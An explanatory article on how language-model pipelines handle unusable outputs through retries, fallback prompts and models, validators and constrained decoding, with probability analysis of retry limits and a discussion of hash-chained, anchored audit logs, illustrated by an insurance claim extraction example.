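# Retries, Fallback Prompts and Audit Logs in Language-Model Pipelines

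## How a pipeline handles an unusable answer

A language-model pipeline is a program that passes data through one or more calls to a language model and uses the answers automatically, usually without anyone reading each one. Companies build pipelines to sort email, fill database records from documents or draft routine replies. Unlike most ordinary software, a pipeline can get a different answer each time it makes the same request, and the code that comes next cannot use some of those answers. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) advises developers to treat every model call as a potential point of failure, since the risk compounds when a program chains several calls.

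Programs check each answer, ask again if it fails the check, and switch to another prompt or model if asking again does not help. Many also log these steps. These practices can make a pipeline more reliable, but they can also hide an error behind a final record that looks clean. Which happens depends largely on what the program checks and what it logs.

### The parts of a pipeline

Suppose an insurer uses a tool to extract the date of the loss, the amount claimed and the cause from each claim letter. One claimant writes that a pipe burst under the kitchen sink on 3 March 2026, and asks the insurer to cover the plumber's $480 charge and the $4,200 cost of a new floor. The amount claimed is therefore $4,680.

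The program first sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, the letter and usually a description of the desired format. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. Some services also accept a seed, a number that should reproduce the same output if nothing else changes. Sypherd and Belle recommend a low temperature where consistency matters, but *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reject the temperature parameter and run at the provider's defaults.

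One request, together with the response or error it returns, is an attempt. A single letter may take several.

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and limits an output must have. The insurer's schema requires a calendar date, a positive number and a short text in JSON, a text format of named fields that programs use to exchange data. A validator is the code that accepts or rejects the answer. In Verma's set-up, which is fairly typical, the prompt includes the schema, and Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, validates the answer. A validator can also enforce rules that relate one field to another. For example, the insurer's might reject a date of loss later than the date of the letter.

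Some providers enforce the format during generation by blocking every token that would break it (constrained decoding). According to *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's guide to its version, developers need not validate or retry badly formatted responses. Verma argues that pipelines still need a validator, because implementations differ in how much of the schema language they support and because that language cannot express rules that span several fields. The two positions are closer than they look, since OpenAI's promise covers only format and the same guide tells developers to handle refusals and answers that hit the length limit.

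An output is valid if the validator accepts it and correct if it matches the contents of the letter. An output with the right date, amount and cause in the wrong format is correct but invalid, while a record with an amount of $480 is valid but wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that schema-conforming output "can still contain mistakes", and that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it always tries to fit the schema. A developer can allow a field to be null so that the model doesn't have to invent a value. If the amount must be a number, the model will tend to supply one even when the letter doesn't mention a sum.

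### Three failures and a refusal

Aalto University's *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks*, a page from a programming course, distinguishes requests that fail, unexpected responses from the provider, and content that does not meet the application's needs. The page advises against reporting all three as one "something went wrong" error, because that discards useful information. Tracing an error later, though, also requires separating unsuitable answers the program can detect from those it cannot.

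Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists several error codes, including those for rate limits (429), internal errors (500), timeouts (504) and overload (529). When one of these errors occurs, the program has no answer to judge and no reason to blame the prompt, so it waits and sends the same request again, normally pausing longer after each failure. The code alone doesn't always show whether a retry will help, because 429 also covers customers who have reached a monthly spending cap, and their requests will keep failing until access resumes.

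Anthropic's official client library retries temporary failures twice by default. One call in the insurer's code can therefore produce three requests, but a log written around that call will record only one.

Invalid output is a different problem because the model has answered but the validator has rejected the answer. Verma's categories of invalid output include JSON inside a markdown fence (the rows of backticks that mark code in a chat window), prose before the JSON, a copy of the schema where the data should be, missing fields, text over a length limit and values outside a permitted list. Waiting does not fix any of these, and some need a change outside the prompt. For example, if the token limit cuts off a response, telling the model that its JSON lacks a closing bracket does not address the cause. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that every successful response includes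 a field giving the reason generation ended, and that if the reason is the token limit, the developer should raise the limit or have the model continue.

When an output is valid but wrong, the validator accepts it (a false acceptance) and the program moves on. No retry starts, because only a rejection triggers one. Only a person or a further rule that compares the output with the source can catch the error. Such rules are harder to write than they sound. For example, the insurer could require the amount to equal the sum of all dollar figures in the letter. That rule would catch the $480 record, but it would also reject every correct record from a letter that mentions the policy's deductible.

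Refusals are separate from these groups. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes safety classifiers, separate checks that can decline a request. The pipeline receives the refusal as a normal response with the HTTP status for success. The content may be empty, and a separate field can name the policy area. The system has worked as intended, even when the request was harmless. Anthropic notes that benign cybersecurity work can trigger the "cyber" category, so a claim letter about a ransomware attack plausibly could too. A program that checks only the content treats an empty answer as invalid output and resends the same letter to a classifier that will probably decline it again. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field because a refusal need not follow the schema.

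### The usual order of responses

In an early account of the options from December 2024, Sypherd and Belle distinguished static, informed and external retries, which are all ways of asking again. A pipeline can also switch to another prompt or model, insert a default value or hand the task to a person. No standard sets the order of these steps and many programs skip some of them, but pipelines commonly start with the smallest change and work up.

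A plain retry, which they call a static retry, sends the same prompt again and relies on sampling to produce a different answer. They advise changing the seed each time to avoid exactly duplicating the failed call, and consider plain retries worthwhile mainly when the output is easy to check, as with parsing JSON.

In an informed retry, the program appends the failed output and the validator's error message to the conversation and asks for a new version. Software libraries now do this automatically. Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms* describes a loop that captures validation errors, formats them as feedback and adds them to the prompt. Spring AI, a Java framework, makes up to three attempts by default. The error message can cover only the problems the validator detected. For example, a parser that stops at a markdown fence reports a syntax error at the first character and nothing about the fields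 inside. The message can also include information missing from the original prompt. One rule in Verma's set-up is not in the instructions, so the model receives it only through the error from a failed attempt.

An external retry sends the faulty output to a model in a new conversation for repair, often under a different role such as "expert debugger". Sypherd and Belle point out that this call will probably need much of the original context. For the insurer, that means the letter. If the developers leave it out to save money, the model can fix the brackets but can't check the amount against the letter.

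A fallback prompt replaces the original instructions, typically with shorter or more explicit ones. This change is larger than it looks in a flow chart, because if two claimants' letters go through different prompts, their claims are in effect read under different rules.

A fallback model takes over a request when the first model's answer is unusable. Anthropic offers this within a single request for most of its models that have safety classifiers. If a classifier declines the request, the service runs it on a recommended model, or on up to three models that the developer has named. Rate limits and overloads on the requested model do not trigger the switch. If the fallback model is overloaded, the service skips it and returns the earlier refusal, so a pipeline may show more refusals under heavy load even if the letters have not changed. The response names the model that answered and lists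 every attempt, but the log will lack these details if the program saves only the response's text.

If no attempt produces a valid answer, the program can insert a default value. Zero is a poor default for a claim amount, since nobody reading the database later can tell it from a real zero. Aalto University recommends designing fallbacks in advance and warns that a retry policy that sounds sensible can still introduce silent failures or misleading defaults.

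A more elaborate default reuses the source data. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) describes a pipeline that rewrites job histories in personal documents. After three failed validations, ordinary code matches each original job to its rewritten version by title and company, copies back any job the model left out, and adds bullet points to any list that is too short. This ensures that each list is long enough, although the paper presents it as a guarantee that no bullet point can go missing. The code takes the added points from the end of the original list, so if the model drops the second of six points, the code appends the original sixth, which the model had already rewritten. The list then has six points, but the sixth appears twice and the second is still missing.

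The last resort is a person. A claims handler costs more than any number of model calls, but can telephone the claimant.

### One claim letter, three attempts

The burst-pipe letter goes through part of this sequence. On attempt 1 the model returns the date, the cause and an amount of 4680, all inside a markdown fence. The parser fails at the first backtick and the validator rejects the answer. On attempt 2 the program adds the error message, and the model returns clean JSON with the date and the cause but no amount. The validator rejects that as well. The program then switches to a fallback prompt, which asks for the same fields and adds that the amount must be a single dollar figure taken from the letter. Attempt 3 returns this:

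`{"date": "2026-03-03", "amount": 480, "cause": "burst pipe"}`

The validator accepts this answer, so the insurer now holds a valid record that is $4,200 too low. The first answer had the correct amount, but the program rejected it because of its markdown fences. One line of code to strip the fences before parsing would have prevented the error. Every component worked as specified, and a dashboard that counts valid final outputs counts the letter as a success. The failure shows up only in first-pass validity, the share of tasks whose first attempt is valid, which the insurer can compute only if it has kept a record of first attempts.

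If the tool logs only the final output, it keeps the line above, probably with a claim number and a time. When the claimant calls to ask why the insurer recorded $480, an employee can confirm the figure but cannot say whether the model missed the sentence about the floor, the program supplied the number itself, or some version of the answer had the right total. An auditor would also want to know which model and prompt produced the record, who approved the instruction to pick a single figure, how many other letters went through the same fallback prompt, and whether those letters also mentioned more than one sum. The last two points matter most for other claimants, and without a record of which prompt each letter received, the insurer cannot list the files to reopen.

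To answer them, the tool would have to record for every attempt the exact prompt or its version number, the settings, the model that responded, the raw answer, the validator's error and the reason for the next step. Anthropic attaches a unique identifier to each response, which would let the insurer match its entries with Anthropic's.

### Audit logs and debugging logs

Most development teams already log some of this to fix bugs. A debugging log is for the people who run the program, so they can change its format when they like, record only a sample of requests, and delete old entries once the bug is gone. An audit log lets a later reviewer, often someone outside the team, establish what happened. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the definition "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events". Reviewers need to be able to tell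 whether somebody has edited that evidence, so designers want audit logs to be tamper-evident, for instance by giving each entry a fingerprint of the one before.

In practice, audit logs and developers' logs often share a system. Latacora's *Lessons in logging, part 2* (2024) contrasts companies whose audit trails are "just fancy logs", which security staff read with the developers' own tools, with companies that write audit entries through a separate interface to separate storage. It places most companies in between.

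Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, make a related complaint that the tools for tracking model development focus on developers' needs and are weak on governance. They describe traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. In their hypothetical example, a bank's mortgage assistant has recommended an unsuitable product, and investigators need the model version, the prompt templates and settings active at the time, and the approvals behind them. In many current deployments, the investigators would have to piece these together from configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

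Reliability, meaning how often the output is correct, is separate from auditability. The insurer could log all three attempts in full and still underpay the claimant, or it could use a tool that is nearly always right and be unable to explain any of its records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it. Retries and fallbacks are meant to improve reliability, but each one adds a step that the audit log has to capture.

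## What probability theory says about retrying

How much a retry helps depends on the chance that the next attempt is valid and the chance that a valid output is correct. Both can change between attempts, because the tasks that need a third attempt are not a random sample of all tasks.

### Inputs that never pass

Let v be the probability that a single attempt gives a valid output. If attempts are independent and v is the same for every input, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − v)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

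1 − (1 − v)^k

With v = 0.8, the chance that at least one of four attempts produces a valid record is 1 − 0.2^4, or 99.84%. Out of 10,000 claim letters, the insurer would expect 16 to end without a valid record.

Now suppose that 5% of the letters can never pass, perhaps because the answer always runs past the token limit, and that the others pass on 84.2% of attempts. First-pass validity is still 80%, since 0.95 × 0.842 ≈ 0.80. But four attempts raise validity to only 94.9%, which leaves about 506 letters without a record.

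| Attempt | Valid so far, all letters alike | Valid so far, 5% never pass | Success rate of this attempt, 5% never pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 92.6% | 63% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 94.6% | 27% |
| 4 | 99.84% | 94.9% | 6% |

The insurer can tell the two cases apart only by the success rate on later attempts, so it needs to log each attempt. If all letters are alike, every attempt succeeds 80% of the time. In the last column, the rate falls sharply after the first attempt because the easy letters leave the queue and the impossible ones stay.

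The formula can overestimate success even when no task is impossible. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that it gives only an upper bound whenever the success rate varies between tasks. This is because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so a task that is harder than average adds more expected failures than one that is easier by the same amount removes. With more attempts, overall success levels off at the share of tasks the model has any chance of solving. Their proof is for correct answers, but the algebra is the same for valid ones. For example, if the letters' pass rates are spread from 0 to 1 with density 4p³, the average is still 0.8 and no letter is impossible, but four attempts leave 1.4% of letters unfinished, about nine times the 0.16% that the formula predicts.

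In practice the gap can be much larger. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed published answers to 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves the average problem 27% of the time, so the formula predicts that ten tries would solve 96% of the problems. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. The numbers don't transfer to claim letters, because the model is old and small and the task is not data extraction, but the mechanism is not specific to mathematics.

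Repeated attempts on one input are also a poor way to measure first-pass validity. Bay and Yearick borrow a correction from survey statistics, where several people from one household give a pollster less information than the same number of strangers. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts on the same task, n attempts provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. In the example with 5% impossible letters, ρ is about 0.21, so the insurer would learn less about its mail from running one letter a thousand times than from running five different letters once each.

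All of this assumes that a plain retry samples a new answer. With a fixed seed or a temperature of zero, it may repeat the same answer, in which case nearly every failure is persistent. The formula also doesn't cover informed retries, because adding the error message to the prompt changes the chance of success. Only experiments can show how often those retries work.

### Wrong answers that pass

A valid output can still be wrong. Suppose 70% of a model's outputs are correct, and the validator accepts every correct output and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 first attempts, it accepts 70 correct and 15 wrong outputs and rejects the other 15, so 82.4% of the accepted outputs (70 out of 85) are correct.

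Retrying does not change that percentage. A second attempt draws from the same distribution and meets the same validator, so the outputs accepted on a second or a tenth attempt are also 82.4% correct. Iyengar gives the exact formula. If a is the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted (here 0.70) and s is the probability that it is accepted at all (0.85), then the probability of ending up with a correct output within N attempts is

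(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, leaving a/s as the ceiling. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ceiling differently, by proving that the accuracy of retrying until acceptance equals the validator's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

With unlimited retries, correct results rise from 70% to 82.4% of inputs, and accepted errors rise from 15% to 17.6%. Of the 15% of inputs that the validator used to reject, 12.4 points become correct records and 2.6 points become unflagged errors. On a dashboard that counts valid outputs, this looks like an improvement from 85% to 100%.

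Retrying may still be worthwhile. Retried letters end up correct 82.4% of the time and wrong 17.6%, a ratio of about 4.7 to 1. If we assign a value of zero to handing a rejected letter to a claims handler, retrying is better on average as long as a wrong record does less than about 4.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That is probably true for a draft reply that someone will read anyway, but it may well not be for a payment.

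A validator that also rejects correct outputs makes things worse. Each false rejection triggers a retry, which may produce a wrong answer that the validator accepts. If it never accepted wrong answers, false rejections would only add attempts. Suppose the insurer's validator cannot parse a comma in a number, so it rejects "4,680" and accepts "480". If it rejects 30% of correct answers for reasons like this and still accepts half of the wrong ones, the ceiling drops from 82.4% to 76.6%.

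The ceiling rises only if the validator or the model improves. A validator that accepted every correct output and one wrong output in ten would raise accuracy to 95.9%, while the average number of attempts, 1/s, would rise only from 1.18 to 1.37. But a developer can't predict from a small trial how much a stricter validator will eventually help. Dorner and colleagues studied validators that score each answer and accept those above an adjustable threshold. They proved that results at lenient thresholds generally do not determine results at strict ones. In their test on a single grade-school maths question, different validators brought similar gains at first, but the gains later diverged.

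### The limit on resampling

The main finding of *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is that false acceptances cap accuracy, whatever the computing budget. At the time, many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones simply by trying more often.

The experiments used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original unit tests as the validator and a much larger set of tests to check whether a program was really correct. In one task, for example, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program converted each number to an integer, and it passed the original tests because they contained no decimals. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger set more often. For several of these models, passing programs were less accurate than a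 single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

They also found that the share of false acceptances grew with the number of attempts, even though the model keeps no memory of earlier attempts. They attribute this to differences in task difficulty, which the 82.4% example left out, and illustrate it with a calculation that uses two kinds of task. With values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. After one rejection, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. As a result, 84% of programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% of those accepted on the second and 42% of those accepted on the third.

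Stroebl and colleagues then weighted the harm of a false acceptance at four times the benefit of a correct program. The best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when they treated computation as free. With a high enough penalty for false acceptances, the best number of attempts was zero. False acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gently for the Code Llama and Command models, a difference the researchers could not explain.

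These experiments are two years old, and their models are far behind current ones. Later work has mostly confirmed the limit, with some corrections. Iyengar re-examined the published programs and measured the share of each model's wrong programs that pass the original HumanEval tests. The share rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This fits the earlier result, because a strong model produces few wrong programs, but those are harder to catch. A developer who moves a pipeline to a better model therefore has to measure the validator's error rates again. For validators that score answers, Iyengar found that adjusting the threshold for each model removed the effect, but a pass/fail schema has no threshold to adjust.

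The size of the original gap is also somewhat uncertain. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, includes one that inspected MBPP programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set. That study found that only about half of these programs were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues had removed 28 MBPP tasks with faulty tests, which addresses part of this problem but perhaps not all.

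The survey also shows that error rates vary widely with the kind of checker. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. For a model that is right 70% of the time, those rates imply ceilings of 100% and about 85%. But these checkers compare an answer with a known solution, and a newly arrived claim letter doesn't have one.

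Asking several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on the same 500 problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking a majority of nine calls to these judges instead of one call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and barely changed final accuracy. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change brought gains of 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. Adding more tests from the same source may not help much either. In *Verification Trap* (2026), which deals with programming tasks that rest on a false premise, going from 5 to 30 verifier-written tests barely changed the rate of wrong selections on HumanEval+.

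### Retrying compared with constrained decoding

Constrained decoding can prevent most format errors without retries, but it can change which valid output the model produces.

Statisticians use the term "rejection sampling" for plain retry until valid, which means drawing a complete output, discarding it if it breaks the rules, and drawing another. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the simplest unbiased method. Unbiased here means that it preserves the relative probabilities of valid outputs. If the model is twice as likely to write one valid answer as another, retrying also returns it twice as often, because discarding the invalid outputs divides both probabilities by the same number.

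At each step, constrained decoding blocks forbidden tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest. It allows a token if any valid ending can follow it, however unlikely that ending is.

Suppose the insurer's schema restricts the cause of loss to a fixed list of two-token codes. The list includes "burst pipe" and "water main" (a break in the utility's pipe under the street), but not "water leak". For the letter about the kitchen sink, the model starts with "water" with probability 0.6 and "burst" with probability 0.4. After "water", it writes "leak" with probability 0.9 and "main" with probability 0.1. After "burst", it always writes "pipe".

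| Output | Model's own probability | Retry until valid | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| water leak (not on the list) | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| burst pipe | 40% | 87% | 40% |
| water main | 6% | 13% | 60% |

Constrained decoding doesn't change the probabilities for the first token, since both "water" and "burst" can begin a valid code. But after "water", only "main" is allowed, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 1. The most likely record now attributes a leak under the claimant's sink to the water company, and the validator accepts it because the code is valid.

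Real models behave very similarly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, asked a model to complete code with the function that computes a matrix's rank in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model's first choice, at 57.44%, was matrix_rank, an old name that this version no longer has. The current name, linalg.matrix_rank, had 19.21%, and matrix_power, which does something else, had 0.20%. Constrained decoding raised matrix_power to 57.70% because it starts with the same tokens as the old name. Plain retrying would have kept the current name about 96 times as likely as matrix_power.

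The distortion can be this large only when the model often breaks the format on its own. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case the distortion grows with the probability of invalid outputs. Blocking tokens never makes a valid output less likely than it originally was, and retrying multiplies the probability of every valid output by 1/v, so the two methods can differ by at most 1 − v in the probability of any result. If the model gives a valid answer to a particular letter 99% of the time, constrained decoding differs from retrying by at most one percentage point. In the example above, v is only 46%, and the difference is 47 points out of a possible 54. Constrained decoding is therefore fairly safe when the model makes only an occasional formatting error, and much less safe when the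 schema forbids the model's most likely answer.

Retrying can also take many model calls. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares retrying the whole output with checking and redrawing each token. In its example, a model writes random zeros and ones, and a rule allows only zeros. For a string of length D, retrying the whole output takes D × 2^D calls on average, and redrawing single tokens takes 2D. At length 20, that is about 21 million calls against 40. The paper also proves that the token-by-token method does not in general preserve the model's relative probabilities for the allowed outputs.

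Constrained decoding does not guarantee a valid result, since the model can keep writing permitted tokens until it reaches the length limit. Dang and colleagues tested this on requests to call a software function, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a limit of 128 tokens. Ordinary token blocking satisfied the JSON schema in about 95% of cases, even though their program kept several candidate outputs in parallel. A method that also estimated how likely each partial output was to end well always satisfied the schema. With 16 candidates, it raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.6%. The improvement is real but small, and dramatic cases like matrix_power are probably not typical.

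Several methods reduce the distortion. *AdapTrack* goes back and changes earlier tokens when the most likely continuation is invalid. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) preserves the model's preferences exactly, as plain retrying does, but avoids beginnings that have already led to invalid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small correction on 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. The correction brings the distribution four to five times closer to the model's own than blocking does, and takes at most 1.25 times as long. These methods need the model's token probabilities during generation, so a developer who uses a commercial service will usually have to choose between the provider's constrained mode and plain retrying. Preserving the model's preferences helps only if they are good. If the model wrongly prefers $480 to $4,680,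 rejection sampling will preserve that error.

### A fallback prompt as a second source

A plain retry samples from the same distribution as the first attempt, while a fallback prompt samples from a different one, with its own rate of valid outputs and its own accuracy. The final database mixes outputs from both distributions.

Suppose the main prompt handles 90% of documents with 95% accuracy, and a fallback prompt handles the remaining 10% with 70% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 92.5%, which is close to the main prompt's accuracy. The fallback prompt produces 10% of the records but 40% of the errors, so it makes sense to look for errors there first, provided that each record includes the name of its prompt. Overall accuracy can also change when neither prompt does. If a new kind of letter doubles the share of documents that reach the fallback, accuracy falls to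 90%.

The fallback prompt receives only the documents that the main prompt failed on, so it may be a mistake to blame the fallback prompt for the 25-point gap and rewrite it. In the two-type model of Stroebl and colleagues, 84% of programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% of those accepted on the second, even though the generator, the prompt and the tests are the same both times. If the second attempt had used a new prompt, a developer comparing the two figures would have seen a gap of about 26 points that the prompt did not cause.

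To measure the effect of the prompt itself, the insurer has to test both prompts on comparable letters. It could run both on a random sample of all incoming mail. A better test would take letters on which the main prompt has already failed, randomly assign half to the main prompt again and half to the fallback, and have a person check the results. This test is more useful in practice because the fallback prompt is only used on letters that the main prompt has failed to process.

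The same reasoning applies to a fallback model. Iyengar shows that mixing in a second model raises the chance of finding a correct answer only if it does better than the first on the tasks that the first still fails. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will, because models tend to fail on the same problems. On the 128 mathematics problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80, and there are 38 problems that each model solves less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures were independent. Using more systems doesn't eliminate shared failures. All 175 systems that Iyengar examined failed on the same 26 of the 500 real software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

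### What the attempts cost

When every input has the same chance v of passing on each attempt, unlimited retrying takes 1/v attempts on average, which is 1.25 for v = 0.8. With a limit of k attempts, the average is (1 − (1 − v)^k) / v, or 1.248 for a limit of four. Retrying adds few attempts on these assumptions because most inputs pass the first time.

Persistent failures raise costs as well as lower the success rate. If 5% of letters can never pass, each of them uses all four attempts, and the average rises to 1.33 attempts per letter. Those letters account for 15% of all calls and produce nothing. Without a limit, the program would retry them forever. Stopping as soon as an output passes saves money compared with requesting a fixed batch of answers. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest tasks, it gave about the same success for 5% to 25% less money.

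When several layers of a pipeline retry, their limits multiply, so the effective limit is often higher than the one a developer set. A call may pass through a client library that retries, inside a validation loop that retries, inside a job queue that retries the whole task. If each of these three layers makes up to four attempts and retries when the layer below fails, one letter can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls. This hardly ever happens in normal operation, but during an outage it happens to every letter, so the pipeline sends up to 64 times its usual traffic to a service that is already failing. Persistent failures would trigger it every day. If the 5% of impossible letters used all 64 calls each, they would account for about three quarters of the insurer's calls. The usual remedies are to retry in only one layer, or to give all layers a shared limit on attempts that is passed along with the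 task.

Waiting between attempts helps with overload, but part of each wait should be random. If a thousand requests fail at the same moment and each program waits exactly ten seconds before retrying, the service gets a thousand requests at once and probably fails again. If each program picks a random delay between zero and ten seconds, the service gets about a hundred requests per second. Programs commonly pick a random delay below a maximum that doubles after each failure, up to some cap.

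Retrying is most dangerous when a call does something besides return text. Suppose the insurer's pipeline can order payments, and the connection drops after the bank has made one but before the confirmation arrives. The program receives no confirmation, just as if the payment had never gone through. If it tries again, the bank pays the claimant twice.

One precaution is to repeat only actions that change nothing. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that checks work done on a computer. During repeated runs, the agent may read files and websites but may not create files or buy things, so every run starts with the computer in the same state. When an action has to change something, the program can attach a unique identifier to it and reuse that identifier on every attempt, so that the receiving service, such as a bank, can recognise and ignore repeats.

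When a pipeline uses a language model, the identifier should come from the claim, not from the model's output. Otherwise, if one attempt orders $480 and the next orders $4,680, the bank will treat them as two different payments and make both. It is safer still to finish all retries and settle on one accepted record before ordinary code orders the payment.

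## What a tamper-evident log can prove

Suppose the insurer has logged all three attempts on the burst-pipe letter, and the claimant disputes the $480. The log is evidence about the insurer, which owns the disk it is stored on. An outsider can conclude more from a tamper-evident log if it is designed to detect tampering by its owner as well as by intruders.

### From a hash to a chain

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, returns 256 bits, which programs usually print as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. A hash function can lose this last property. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a tutorial on public logs, notes that SHA-1 was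 a reasonable choice in 1995, but by 2017 researchers had shown a practical way to make two messages with the same hash.

A hash works as a commitment as long as the hash function remains unbroken. If the insurer gives the claimant the hash of a file today, it cannot pass off a different file as the original next year.

A hash chain extends this to a log that keeps growing. Each entry's hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

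H_i = SHA-256(H_{i−1} || record_i)

The sign || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain needs a starting value, for which Ojewale and colleagues use the fixed word "GENESIS" in their prototype. The claim letter produces three records:

- **Record 1:** main prompt; amount 4680 inside a markdown fence; rejected for a syntax error.
- **Record 2:** main prompt plus the error message; no amount; rejected for a missing field.
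- **Record 3:** fallback prompt; amount 480; accepted.

Because H₃ covers H₂, which covers H₁, it depends on all three records.

Suppose an employee wants to hide that the $480 first appeared after the fallback prompt asked for a single figure. The employee edits record 2 to make it look as if the model had already returned 480 and the pipeline had rejected it for a format error. To check the log, a verifier hashes each record together with the stored hash before it and compares the result with the record's own stored hash. This table uses invented four-character codes in place of the hashes.

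| Entry | Original log | Record 2 edited | H₂ replaced as well | H₂ and H₃ replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e, passes | 7c1e, passes | 7c1e, passes | 7c1e, passes |
| 2 | a94b, passes | a94b, **fails** | 05d3, passes | 05d3, passes |
| 3 | e260, passes | e260, passes | e260, **fails** | 91f7, passes |

The edit alone makes verification fail at entry 2. Recomputing H₂ moves the failure to entry 3, and recomputing H₃ as well removes it. The formula uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can do this, and a laptop can recompute a million entries in seconds.

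Developers of such logs generally acknowledge that someone who controls both the log and its verifier can rewrite the log undetected. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, explains that one administrator controls both the system's log and its verifier. The chain therefore detects accidental damage and tampering by people without that administrator's access, but not a rewrite by the administrator. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for logging AI-assisted data work, lists the same gap. A claimant therefore learns little when the insurer says that its own chain passes verification.

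### A copy outside the owner's control

The remedy is an anchor, a copy of the latest hash that the insurer cannot change. Suppose the program emails H₃ to an outside auditor on the evening of the claim. The auditor holds e260, but the rewritten log ends in 91f7. The employee cannot find another version of record 2 that still produces e260 without breaking SHA-256. The auditor needs to see only the 64-character hash that evening, not any claim data.

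The auditor should also keep the number of entries. If the employee deletes record 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, because a valid chain stays valid when entries are removed from its end.

An anchor covers only the entries that existed when the auditor received it. Zhou (2026) tested this in *CATP*, a logging and permission tool for coding agents, using a 600-entry log with an outside checkpoint at entry 400. The checkpoint revealed the tampering when the log was cut to 350 entries, but not when it was cut to 550. More frequent anchors shorten the unprotected stretch. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) calculate in *Agent Flight Recorder* that at one event per second, anchoring every 10 events leaves 10 seconds unprotected, and anchoring every 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes. They also note that an operator can delay an anchor on purpose, so somebody outside has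 to notice when one is late.

The anchor's holder must be independent of the insurer. Brömme (2026) notes in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that an append-only log run by the operator still requires trust in the operator. An auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain can hold the hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain when the disputing parties have not agreed on whom to trust, but concede that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when they have. An insurer and its regulator can probably agree on a third party to trust.

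An anchor from six o'clock shows that the records existed by then, but not that the attempts happened at the times written in them. The anchor also contains no records, so if the insurer loses the log, the anchor proves that a log existed but cannot restore it.

### Secret keys, and who holds them

Another way to stop people from recomputing the chain is to use a keyed hash, usually HMAC, which takes a secret key as well as the data. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on safety controls for autonomous agents, proves that someone without the key can't alter an entry and pass verification without forging a valid tag for a message the keyholder never authenticated. The proof does not cover the removal of entries after the last checkpoint.

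A keyed chain stops a hacker who can write to the disk but doesn't have the key. But the program needs the key for every entry, so the key is often stored on the same server as the log. The insurer also has the key and can still rewrite everything. An auditor who is given a copy can make tags as well as check them. If the insurer and the auditor later produce different logs, a court cannot tell from the tags which of them forged one.

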